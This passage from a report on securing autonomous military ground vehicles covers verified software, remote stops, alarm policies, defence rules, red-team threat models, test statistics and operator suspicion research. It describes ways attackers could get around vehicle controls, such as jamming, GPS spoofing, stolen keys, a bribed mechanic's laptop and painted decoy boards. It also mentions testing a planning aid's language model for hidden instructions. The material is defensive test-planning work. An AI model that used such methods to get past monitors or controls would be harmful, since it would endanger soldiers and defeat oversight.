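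*v*²/(2*a*) = 1.67²/(2 × 2) ≈ 0.7 metres

so they write software that brakes one metre before an obstacle and prove that the vehicle will never hit a wall. On a wet slope with a full load, the brakes manage only 0.5 metres per second every second, and the vehicle needs 2.8 metres. It hits the wall at almost 5 kilometres an hour. The program has done exactly what the engineers proved it would do, but their assumption about the brakes was wrong.

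HACMS also left much of communications security out of its scope, and Draper Laboratory reports that the finished vehicles had weaknesses there. This is a large omission for an army that expects routine jamming.

The red team ran its tests before AI systems could carry out long attacks by themselves. This matters more for the tests than for the proofs, because a proof covers every attacker, however skilled, as long as its assumptions hold. AI should therefore make proven isolation more valuable, but it will also help attackers search the surrounding unverified code for flaws.

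DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, although it gives no test results for either. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, the programme's success led to a clause in an American defence law directing the Department of Defense to study such methods. Cofer (2022) describes work to automate the HACMS methods and extend them to larger systems.

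### Why the detector has no such proof

The verified kernel took much more work than CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions), which needed about three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is because it is harder to write down exactly what a kernel should do, and because a kernel doesn't divide neatly into parts that engineers can verify one at a time.

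A large neural network is worse on both counts. Proving that the detector finds every person would require an exact rule, in terms of pixel values, for when a picture contains a person, even a soldier lying under a poncho at dusk. Nobody knows how to write such a rule, which is why engineers train a network instead. The network's answer also depends on millions of numbers acting together, not on separate parts that each have a clear function. The planning aid is even harder to specify, because whether a route is good depends on what the enemy does next. Robustness certificates don't solve this problem, because they show only that small changes to an image won't change the network's answer, not that the original answer was right.

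Engineers can still prove properties of the software around the network. For example, they can prove that the software never requests more than 6 kilometres an hour, whatever the detector reports, without having to define a person. If the detector misses a wounded soldier, the vehicle will still drive at him, but slowly enough for someone to intervene.

### Limits outside the main computer

A limit works best if the software it restrains cannot change it. The Little Bird's geofence was a separate monitor that overrode the other software when the helicopter was about to leave its permitted area. The verified kernel protected the monitor from tampering.

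A geofence works only if the vehicle's position data is accurate. If a spoofer shifts the reported position 200 metres west, the vehicle can drive 200 metres past the eastern edge without triggering the monitor. The supply vehicle should therefore have a second limit that doesn't use satellites, such as a counter on the wheels that cuts the power after 5 kilometres.

Mechanical limits, such as the vehicle's low gearing, are harder to attack from a distance. On the armed version, metal stops could prevent the gun from turning towards the soldiers behind it. But a hijacker could get round the stops by turning the whole vehicle, so a switch should also cut power to the gun whenever the brakes are off, so that the vehicle can't shoot while driving.

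The designers of the HACMS aircraft assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, and Cofer and colleagues see no straightforward remedy if an attacker steals that user's identity. An army can at least limit what each identity can do. The Little Bird already gives ground stations different levels of authority, so a station that can point the camera cannot necessarily change the route. Similarly, a medic's tablet could call the supply vehicle to a casualty without being able to send it towards enemy lines.

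### Stopping the vehicle from a distance

Soldiers in the American surveys asked for emergency stops, but Danks warns that an enemy will try to press any off button. How much the enemy gains depends on how the stop works. A vehicle with a stop command keeps going until it receives an order to halt, while one with a permission signal keeps going only as long as it receives that signal.

| Event | Stop command | Permission signal |
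|---|---|---|
| An enemy jams the radio, or a hill blocks it | nobody can stop the vehicle remotely | the vehicle stops |
| The operator is wounded | the vehicle keeps going | the vehicle stops |
| An enemy steals the key | the enemy can stop the vehicle | the enemy can keep it going against the operator's wishes |

A stop command suits the unarmed vehicle better, because jamming is common and a permission signal would let any jammer strand the vehicle and its water in the open. The stop command should have its own key, different for each vehicle, and should never be able to start the motor. An enemy who stole the key could then halt one vehicle but not steer it. Someone would have to walk to the vehicle to restart it, which is inconvenient and sometimes dangerous, but allowing remote restarts would also let an intruder with a stolen control unit restart it.

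Removing the radio would leave no remote stop for an enemy to attack, but nobody could recall the vehicle, as Scharre warned about weapons without communication links. A time limit reduces this problem. Suppose a trip of 2 kilometres takes 20 minutes and the limit controller cuts the power after 30. If the staff discover after 5 minutes that an enemy has altered the vehicle's software, it can travel at most another 2.5 kilometres at the same speed. That may still be far enough to take a map of the platoon's positions to the enemy, so a working radio is worth the risk on most trips.

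### Stopping on suspicion

Designers could also make the vehicle stop by itself whenever it detects signs of an attack. Suppose a hijacking of the unarmed vehicle causes 2 casualties on average, as in the earlier example, and an unnecessary stop causes 0.05, because soldiers run out of water or have to fetch the load under fire. If *q* is the share of alarms that are real hijackings, stopping is the better choice when

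2*q* > 0.05

or when more than 1 alarm in 40 is real.

The enemy can change *q* by causing false alarms. For example, the army might set the vehicle to stop when an alarm goes off because 2 alarms in 40 are real. If the enemy notices, it could use a cheap transmitter to cause false alarms until only 2 in 200 are real, and the stops would then do more harm than the hijackings would. If the army then tells the vehicle to ignore alarms, the enemy can stop faking them and hijack it instead.

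A response that does little harm when the alarm is false avoids most of this. The vehicle can slow down, stop using the suspect sensor, refuse changes to its route and alert the operator. At 3 kilometres an hour instead of 6, it travels about 4 metres instead of 8 in the five seconds the emergency cord takes to cut the power. The enemy can still delay the water by faking alarms but can't stop it from arriving.

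Stronger evidence justifies a full stop. For example, the limit controller may find that the driving software no longer matches its digital signature. A damaged memory chip could cause this, but that is hardly more reassuring than an attack. An enemy would also have to get into the vehicle to trigger this alarm, which is much harder than pointing a transmitter at it.

### Recommended settings

| Event | Unarmed vehicle | Armed vehicle |
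|---|---|---|
| The radio link fails | continue slowly by camera to the next planned halt, for at most 10 minutes | the same, with the gun locked at once |
| Sensors disagree | slow down, stop using the suspect sensor, alert the operator | the same, with the gun locked |
| The software fails its signature check | stop until a mechanic reloads it | stop, lock the gun and unload it by hand before the repair |
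| Someone sends the stop command | stop, and restart only at the vehicle | the same, with two people needed to unlock the gun |
| A soldier pulls the cord | cut the motor's power | cut power to the motor and the gun |

When the unarmed vehicle loses its link, it keeps driving and navigates by camera, so that jamming can't strand it and false satellite signals can't mislead it. The 10-minute limit keeps it from going more than a kilometre without supervision. If the camera itself is suspect, the vehicle should stop, because it has no other way to see people in its path.

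A vehicle evacuating a casualty needs different settings. A wounded soldier can't walk away if the vehicle stops under fire, and can't easily reach the cord. A medic should walk beside the vehicle and steer it with a wired handset while the radio is switched off. This puts the medic at risk, but most casualties need someone with them anyway.

Unlike the motor, the gun needs a permission signal, which the operator should send by holding down a switch. If the signal stops, a circuit separate from the main computer should lock the gun within half a second. An enemy could therefore disable the gun by jamming the signal, and would probably do so just before an ambush, so the platoon has to carry enough weapons to fight without it.

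Even with these settings, a hijacker could turn the gun on friendly troops while the operator is holding down the switch. If the operator takes a second and a half to notice and let go, and the lock takes another half second, a gun that fires 600 rounds a minute will fire 20 rounds. The metal stops protect the soldiers behind the vehicle, but not those who have moved in front of it. A commander who can't keep everyone out of the gun's arc should send the unarmed version.

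## Tests and rules before fielding

Officials have to approve the armed and unarmed vehicles before a commander can choose between them. The rules require protection against attack but mostly don't state how much is enough, so approval depends heavily on which attacks the testers tried and how hard they tried.

### The American directive on weapons

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes methods after meeting a defence, so testers who only repeat a fixed script of attacks have not imitated one.

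The Department of Defense worded the 2012 version more strictly, writing that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries. Scharre (2023) called the new wording "a softer requirement". It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure success against an enemy who can change tactics. But the directive gives no figure for "sufficient", so two officials could read the same test report and reach opposite decisions.

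Protection also has to match the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". A machine gun among friendly troops therefore needs much more protection than a device that can only jam a drone.

If the gun chooses its own targets, three senior officials normally have to approve the armed vehicle before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that:

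- the cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures;
- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action;
- engineers have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- trained operators can understand its controls and see its status;
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

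The reprogramming requirement creates a risk, because an attacker could use the fast route for corrections to install a malicious update. Testers should attack that route as they would any other way into the system.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver would let a programme skip the three signatures but not the tests, which the directive requires separately. A provision listed by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Outsiders have few other ways to check. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

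The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a revision of the directive by 3 September and requires a review every year after that. Applicants should check which version is in force. The revision could loosen the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier Pentagon order which implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints.

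### Rules for software and suppliers

The directive covers only weapons, so the security of the unarmed vehicle and the planning aid depends on general rules for military software and AI. Those rules also apply to the armed version.

A Pentagon instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" has been in force since 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat code written by AI as "unverified input" and review it for security flaws. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* adds that programmes must keep a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a piece of software, including those that other components depend on. If a researcher finds a flaw in a common piece of video software,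 an army with such a list can look up which vehicles contain it instead of asking each supplier and waiting for a reply.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems, covering threats such as model tampering and prompt injection. It also orders a framework of security requirements for companies that supply AI. The act itself does not set a numerical standard that testers could apply to an autonomous vehicle.

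The White House memorandum is more demanding. It requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that troops depend on. Read literally, this means a system must be impossible to hack, a standard nobody can meet. Agencies can use "contractual clauses or other means", but while a contract may restrain a supplier, it can't restrain an enemy. The memorandum's orders for baseline AI security practices and standard test methods are more useful, and drafts are due for review by early October 2026. Some of the test methods may stay classified, so a foreign buyer or a small supplier might never see them.

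### British, NATO and international texts

Britain's main text is JSP 936, a defence ministry publication. Its current version dates from November 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The Cove quotes its standard of "appropriate human oversight", which concerns who makes decisions. The ministry's AI principles cover security separately and require systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The word "demonstrably" matters to a buyer because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the vehicle is secure. NATO's principles, agreed in 2021 and revised in 2024, similarly provide for testing of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life.

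The main international text that mentions hacking is a set of eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, adopted the principles in 2019. One covers safeguards for new weapons, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the danger that terrorists might acquire them. But the principle is only that states should consider these things, so a government could comply without changing anything.

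The treaty's review conference of November 2026 left this unchanged. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that delegates agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) states that nearly 100 of the 128 member states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The treaty works by consensus, so any one of the opponents can block a binding text.

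Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law still applies. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. A commander who knew that an enemy could easily redirect a gun towards a village would probably struggle to argue that fielding it met that duty.

| Text | Unarmed vehicle | Armed vehicle | Force |
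|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomous weapons | no | yes | binding inside the Pentagon |
| US software instruction | yes | yes | binding inside the Pentagon |
| White House memorandum | AI only | AI only | binding on agencies, but gives nobody a right to sue |
| Britain's JSP 936 | AI only | AI only | binding inside the ministry |
| NATO principles | AI only | AI only | political commitment |
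| 2019 guiding principle | no | if it counts as an autonomous weapon | political commitment |

### Deciding whom the testers should imitate

A test plan starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they start with. For the supply vehicle, it might include these four attackers:

| Attacker | Starts with | Wants | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare crew nearby | jammer, spoofer, painted boards | to strand the vehicle or lead it off the track | field trial with real transmitters |
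| Technical unit in the rear | a captured vehicle and tablet, several months | an exploit for the whole fleet | red team with a vehicle to take apart |
| Bribed mechanic | valid laptop and password | altered steering software | red team that starts from the laptop |
| Spy inside the supplier | the key that signs updates | a malicious update on every vehicle | red team allowed to sign a file |

Leaving out a row can reverse the verdict. Someone with the mechanic's laptop may hack a vehicle in an hour even if it resists every radio attack, and testers who never tried the laptop would report that the vehicle is secure.

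The plan also has to specify how much the testers know. They can start with only a view of the vehicle, with the manuals and a stolen password, or with the complete source code. Giving them the code makes up for some of the advantage a real enemy would have, since a red team may have six weeks, while the enemy's technical unit could have a year and a captured vehicle. Suppliers often prefer the first option, arguing that an enemy won't have the code, but a failed attack is more informative when the testers had it, because they are less likely to have failed merely because they ran out of time to understand the design.

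A second team, given no information about the system, can test from outside by trying to reach the vehicle while an ordinary crew operates it. This gives some idea of how much work the first steps of an attack take. If there is money for only one team, that team should have access to the code.

### From single parts to the whole platoon

Testers usually attack the parts separately before attacking the complete vehicle. They can replay an old command to the radio, send it millions of malformed messages and watch for crashes, or drive the camera past printed patterns at dusk. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and engineers can tell from them which part to fix. The directive requires repeated cyber testing of this sort for weapons so that designers can correct flaws before the design is final.

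Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. For example, a vehicle's radio software might correctly handle jamming by letting the vehicle continue slowly on its camera, while its detector correctly stops it for anything that looks like a wall. An enemy could then jam the link and put up a board painted to look like a wall. The vehicle would stop in the open, and no operator could tell it that the wall is fake. Tests of the individual components would not include this attack.

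Full-system red teaming includes the vehicle, its operator, the platoon, the mechanic and headquarters in one exercise and allows attackers to combine methods. A safety officer can stop the exercise, and the gun either doesn't fire or fires only a harmless laser. The team should record the time and access each attack required, which parts of the system it reached and what would have happened to people nearby. Realistic tests with false navigation signals are hard to run because the signals can mislead aircraft. Testers may have to feed them into the receiver by cable or work in a shielded hall, where the vehicle can't drive long distances over muddy ground.

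The US Army already runs exercises that could include such attacks. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe six events, ranging from a table-top war game to live fire, at which they measured the trust of 114 soldiers. In one three-week exercise, 18 soldiers used systems in mock battles by day and night. Eleven of them belonged to a platoon that trained with an armed drone, and they rated their trust in it before and after training and after missions.

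The live-fire event had many malfunctions. Eighteen soldiers used three drones to drop training rounds until all three broke. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice. But Mezzacappa and colleagues describe no cyber-attack or spoofing in any of the six events, so the soldiers' trust scores reflect how the machines behaved without such interference.

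A statistical analysis of the questionnaire answers produced four groups of questions, one of which made little sense, and Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly. An approval office should therefore not accept a high trust score as evidence of security. The office could ask the Army to add a red team to the mock battles, since the soldiers, terrain and cameras are already there.

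### What auditors have found

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities that testers had found earlier.

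Some programme officials believed their weapons were secure and dismissed certain results as unrealistic. The GAO thought the weapons might be more vulnerable than the tests suggested, because testers had limited time and did not imitate the most capable enemies. These findings are old and mostly concern crewed or remotely operated weapons, but the uncorrected vulnerabilities are still instructive, because a test improves security only if someone fixes what it finds. An approval office that receives a test report should also ask for the list of vulnerabilities from the previous report, to check whether they were fixed.

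The office later found that contracts were one cause. Three of the five it reviewed for a 2021 report had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. A supplier with such a contract could deliver an easily hacked vehicle and still demand payment.

The GAO's report of 14 October 2026 was specifically about AI. The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten weapons and tools, out of more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

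- Six had identified risks in using their project in operations.
- Four said that its requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment.

The first figure may be partly good news, since a team that has identified a risk has at least looked for one. The third is more worrying for security, because an attack that begins after fielding won't appear in any earlier test. But ten projects are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, three in ten would be consistent with a rate of about 7% to 65% across all projects. Some of the ten were also at an early stage.

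The same report found that the Pentagon had filled only three of ten authorised posts in its responsible AI division by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Department of Defense's directive makes the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, responsible for judging whether weapons under its oversight have met test standards that include enemy action. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office's staff cut to 46 people, roughly half the previous number, leaving fewer people to check that programmes follow the directive.

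### A red team for military AI

Traditional red teams can break into networks, and academic researchers can fool a detector with a patch, but few teams can do both against a moving vehicle. To supply these skills, DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a model AI red team that combines physical attacks, adversarial inputs, cyber-attacks and electronic warfare. It concentrates on autonomous ground and air systems close to deployment.

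DARPA's earlier GARD programme produced tools and defences, whereas SABER is meant to measure how well complete systems withstand attack in realistic exercises. That would be more useful to a commander. An adversarial patch that fools a detector in the laboratory may not matter if the vehicle also has a laser rangefinder, and only a test of the whole vehicle would show this.

DARPA's public description of SABER sets out methods and goals but gives no rates of successful attack. Until DARPA publishes some, the programme's existence should not count in favour of any vehicle. A supplier who mentions SABER should have to show that the SABER team tested the model being offered, and provide the results.

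### What sixty failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team attacks the vehicle 60 times and never gains control. If every attack has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a vehicle withstands all 60 test attacks, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 4.9%, at 95% confidence. A vehicle that one attack in 21 could defeat would still have about a 5% chance of withstanding all 60, so the testers can't confidently rule out a rate that high. The true rate may be much lower. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a quick approximation of the upper limit.

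| Failed attacks, with no success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

The unarmed vehicle described earlier was worth using if enemies hijacked it on fewer than 1 trip in 100. If they attempt a hijacking on one trip in five, each attempt must succeed less than 5% of the time, and 60 failed test attacks are just enough to support that. If they try on every trip, the army needs about 300. The armed version had to stay below 1 in 8,000, which would take about 24,000 failed attacks to support if enemies try on every trip. At ten attacks a day, that testing would last more than six years, and the supplier would have replaced the software dozens of times by then. Counting failed attacks therefore can't show that the armed version is safe enough, so the case for it would have to rest on physical limits and proofs.

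These bounds hold only for attacks drawn at random from the kinds the testers tried. Suppose the 60 attacks consisted of ten each of six kinds. For any one kind, ten failed attacks give an upper bound of 26%. To be 95% confident about all six at once, the bound for each rises to 38%. An enemy who finds the weakest of the six will use it every time, so 38% is a fairer figure than 4.9% for someone who fears a careful opponent. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 477 failed attacks of each kind, or 2,862 in total. Even then, there would be no bound for a seventh kind that nobody tried.

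Repeating a test can also give false confidence. If the radio rejects a replayed command because its number is old, it will reject the same command the next 59 times for the same reason, so the 60 trials provide little more evidence than one. Sixty drives past a painted board at different distances and in different light provide more evidence, because those differences might affect the result.

If one of the 60 attacks succeeds, the upper bound rises to 7.7%, but the reason the attack succeeded matters more than the percentage. An attack that worked once because of a flaw in the steering software may work every time after some practice. The testers should find the flaw, have the supplier fix it and attack the fix. The supplier should not report "59 out of 60" for the repaired vehicle, because that result came from testing it before the repair.

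Two teams that search for flaws separately can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about 4. This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the real number is probably higher. If the teams have almost no flaws in common, the estimate is very large, and the army should conclude that testing has found only a small share of them.

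Another useful measure is the effort an attack takes. If four people with the source code needed 15 working days to take over the steering, the attack took 60 person-days. That might stop a criminal but not a state, and AI tools are reducing the effort needed. The testers should have the same tools, or their figure will be out of date by the time the vehicle is fielded.

### Retesting after an update

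The supplier updates the vehicle's software every few weeks, so the army may have already replaced the version tested by the time a six-week red-team exercise is reported. Repeating the full exercise after each update would be impossible, but skipping tests altogether would be reckless because an update can reopen an old flaw or add a new one.

The directive requires appropriate testing of any change to a weapon after its initial operational tests, and monitoring to identify when more testing is necessary. An army could translate this into a schedule for both versions of the vehicle:

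| What changed | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Map data | signature check and automatic tests |
| Retrained detector | every saved adversarial test, plus new attacks designed for this version |
| Radio or steering software | component tests, plus a short red-team attack with the new code |
| Planning aid's language model | hidden instructions, false reports and ordinary requests it might refuse |
| Nothing, but the enemy has a new method | that method against the current version |

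Good separation between components reduces the retesting needed after a change. If a change to the map display cannot affect the steering computer, the earlier test results for the steering still hold. Without that separation, even a small change can force testers to start again.

A modified autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, its missions or the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from what officials approved. People may disagree about what counts as substantial. For example, a supplier might call retraining a detector routine maintenance, although the new model could behave quite differently towards a person in a poncho. To prevent such disputes, officials should list in the approval the kinds of change that will end it.

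### The cost of waiting

While the vehicle is being tested, soldiers carry the supplies on foot. In the earlier example, this caused 3 casualties per 100 trips, compared with 1 when the vehicle was used and not hacked. A red-team exercise that delays the vehicle's use by 300 trips therefore leads to 6 more casualties than using an unhacked vehicle for those trips.

A security exercise can still be worth the delay in fielding. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that it finds a flaw the enemy would otherwise have used against all 1,000 vehicles at once, causing 2 casualties per vehicle. On average, the exercise prevents 20 casualties. If the army were buying only 100 vehicles, it would prevent 2, and the delay would do more harm than good. The comparison depends on guesses about the enemy, but it explains why a large fleet deserves a longer test than a small trial batch.

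The Pentagon has recently been pushing for faster decisions. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must document the reason, and if an office has not acted after 30 days, the applicant notifies the Secretary's office. Officials can give interim or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

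The memorandum does not apply to supply vehicles, but conditional approval would suit them. The army could send 20 unarmed vehicles to a few units while the red team continues testing. This would avoid some of the casualties from carrying loads and limit any shared flaw to 20 machines. But if a refusal needs a written defence and an approval doesn't, officials are under pressure to approve, and a tired one may well do so. Both decisions should therefore need the same evidence.

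Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to speed up autonomous warfare, is under similar pressure. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its leaders want a new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised that systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which ones to expand. This is a sensible way to find machines that work in rough field conditions, but it is likely to miss an exploit that the enemy is saving for later unless the exercises include attackers who are really trying to win.

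It also matters who runs the tests. The National Law Review describes a Senate proposal for a robotics command with its own authority over operational testing. Testers close to the troops would learn quickly what soldiers need. But a command that has promised to deliver vehicles by a certain date has an incentive to pass them, so the red team should report to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline.

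### The evidence a commander should see

A commander won't read 400 pages of test results before a mission. A two-page evidence file is enough if it covers both what the testers did and what they did not do. The table shows a file for the unarmed vehicle, with invented entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | software 7.2, detector trained in March |
| Attackers imitated | jamming crew, technical unit with a captured vehicle, bribed mechanic |
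| Attackers left out | spy inside the supplier |
| Testers and access | four people from outside the company, six weeks, source code, two vehicles |
| Radio and navigation attacks | 300, of which none gained control of the steering and 41 stopped the vehicle |
| Worst result | altered steering software from the mechanic's laptop in two days |
| What limited the harm | speed stayed below 6 kilometres an hour, and the cord worked in 20 out of 20 pulls |
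| Known flaw | the laptop accepts any USB device, with a fix due in May |
| Remaining risk accepted by | name, office and date |
| Valid until | the next change to the steering software, or six months |

The radio results in this file look good, but jammers and spoofers still stopped the vehicle in 41 of 300 attacks, so it should not carry a platoon's only water. The laptop is a serious weakness. The commander can reduce the risk until May by keeping it in a locked room, requiring two people for any software change and excluding vehicles that another unit has serviced. The cord needs more tests, because 20 successful pulls are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

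The commander should be able to question someone from the red team, not only the supplier's representative. The answer to "What would you have tried with another month?" may be more useful than anything in the table.

A file that describes unfixed flaws would also be valuable to the enemy. Soldiers don't need details such as how the testers got into the laptop, so the methods belong in a protected annex. But everyone who works near the vehicle should know the consequences. They need to know to stay ten metres away, where the cord is, and that nobody has tested the vehicle against a spy at the supplier. If an officer withholds this, the soldiers bear a risk that someone else has accepted without telling them.

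### Results that should stop fielding

Some results should stop fielding of either version until someone corrects the problem and the testers try again:

- An attacker gained control of movement, and the speed limit or the emergency cord did not hold.
- One stolen tablet, key or signed file gave control of more vehicles than the army has decided it can afford to lose.
- The testers could not restore a clean version of the software after an attack.
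- The version for delivery differs from the tested version in a part that affects steering, braking or updates, and nobody has retested that part.
- The supplier refused to let the testers examine a part that could cause harm.
- No official will sign for the remaining risk.

For the armed version, the army should also stop fielding if any attack aimed or fired the gun, even one that required the full six weeks and the source code, because an enemy would need to succeed only once. It should do the same if the lock failed to disable the gun within its half second, whether an attacker or a loose wire caused the delay.

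Other test results justify fielding the vehicle with restrictions. If jamming strands the unarmed vehicle, commanders can limit it to routes where soldiers can reach it. If painted boards fool its camera, an operator can stay within sight of it. If testers ran out of time before they tried the mechanic's laptop, the army can field a few vehicles and ban software changes until that test is done. Each restriction needs a date and a named person who will check it, because a forgotten temporary restriction offers no protection.

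When the need is urgent, it can be reasonable to accept more risk from the unarmed vehicle, particularly if the alternative is sending people through shellfire. A commander who accepts that risk should see the failed test result and sign next to it. If the staff instead change the test after the vehicle fails, by removing the laptop or giving the attackers two days instead of six weeks, the next commander will see a pass in the file and won't know that the laptop needs to be locked up.

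## Helping operators notice and answer an attack

Testers cannot try everything, so some attacks will reach a vehicle that passed every test, and the operator may be the first to notice. A person can use knowledge that the vehicle lacks. For example, an operator who knows there should be a burnt-out truck at a bend can notice that the camera doesn't show one. But people get tired, watch the wrong display and explain away odd behaviour, and they can't see an attack that has no visible effect.

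Operators need training to respond well to an attack. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier work at the University of Virginia, where operators without special training did not respond in time to a detected attack or reliably choose a good remedy. They did not know what attacks could do, how well the remedies worked or how quickly an attacker could react to them.

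### What suspicion consists of

Much of this research uses a theory of suspicion from psychology. In *The construct of suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield define suspicion as uncertainty, extra mental effort (such as looking for other explanations) and a belief that someone may intend harm, all at the same time. An operator who sees the supply vehicle turn towards a ditch and wonders which part has failed has the first two, but becomes suspicious only if they also think an enemy may have caused the turn.

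Bobko and colleagues' review suggests that trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it. An operator who has seen fifty good supply runs may therefore be slower to suspect an attack.

Suspicion also takes effort, so people may not be able to keep it up. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) describes preliminary results from 370 people whose suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. In another experiment, people watched videos of students who might have cheated. They became more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, especially if someone working for the experimenters voiced suspicion. Members of a platoon might similarly convince one another that a hijacking had happened, without any new evidence.

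### Officers with a detector that can fail

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 32 Air Force officers went through eight scenarios with a ground vehicle and an automatic attack detector called Sentinel. Sentinel missed an attack in some scenarios and raised a false alarm in others.

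Sentinel looks for behaviour that makes no sense, such as a drone changing its route when the pilot has sent no order to change it. This example comes from AFCEA's *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*, an article by Barry Horowitz, who led work on Sentinel and is one of Gay's co-authors. Checking for route changes without an order would not catch an enemy who sends the order from a stolen control unit.

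When the detector raised a false alarm, 95.3% of the officers' responses were highly desirable. The officers had more trouble with missed attacks. They grew more suspicious even without an alert, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and counted 21.9% as over-reliance on the detector. The percentages are consistent with 64 responses to each kind of failure, or two scenarios per officer. If the two groups don't overlap, 25 of the 64 responses to missed attacks were poor, compared with 3 of 64 for false alarms.

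Gay and colleagues measured performance by how desirable the response was and how long it took. Across the experiment, the officer and detector together performed worse when suspicion was higher. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion makes operators worse, because a missed attack could have both raised suspicion and made the task harder. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

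| Scenario | Officer | Suspicion (1–7) | Performance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | relaxed | 2 | 86 |
| False alarm | wary | 3 | 90 |
| Missed attack | relaxed | 5 | 56 |
| Missed attack | wary | 6 | 60 |

Across all four rows, more suspicion is associated with worse performance, but within each scenario the wary officer does better. To find out whether suspicion helps or hurts, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen group of officers more suspicious and give everyone the same scenarios. The scoring also matters, because an officer who spends a minute on a sensible check gets a worse time than one who guesses correctly.

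The evidence on response time is also unclear. *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay's dissertation on the same research, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Taken literally, this would mean that more suspicious officers responded faster, which is hard to reconcile with the slower responses to missed attacks. Perhaps Gay scored time so that a higher number meant a quicker response. The dissertation and the article both report that an alert alone does not make operators suspicious. The alert prompts them to look for more information, which may then make them suspicious.

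### Checking the camera against the map

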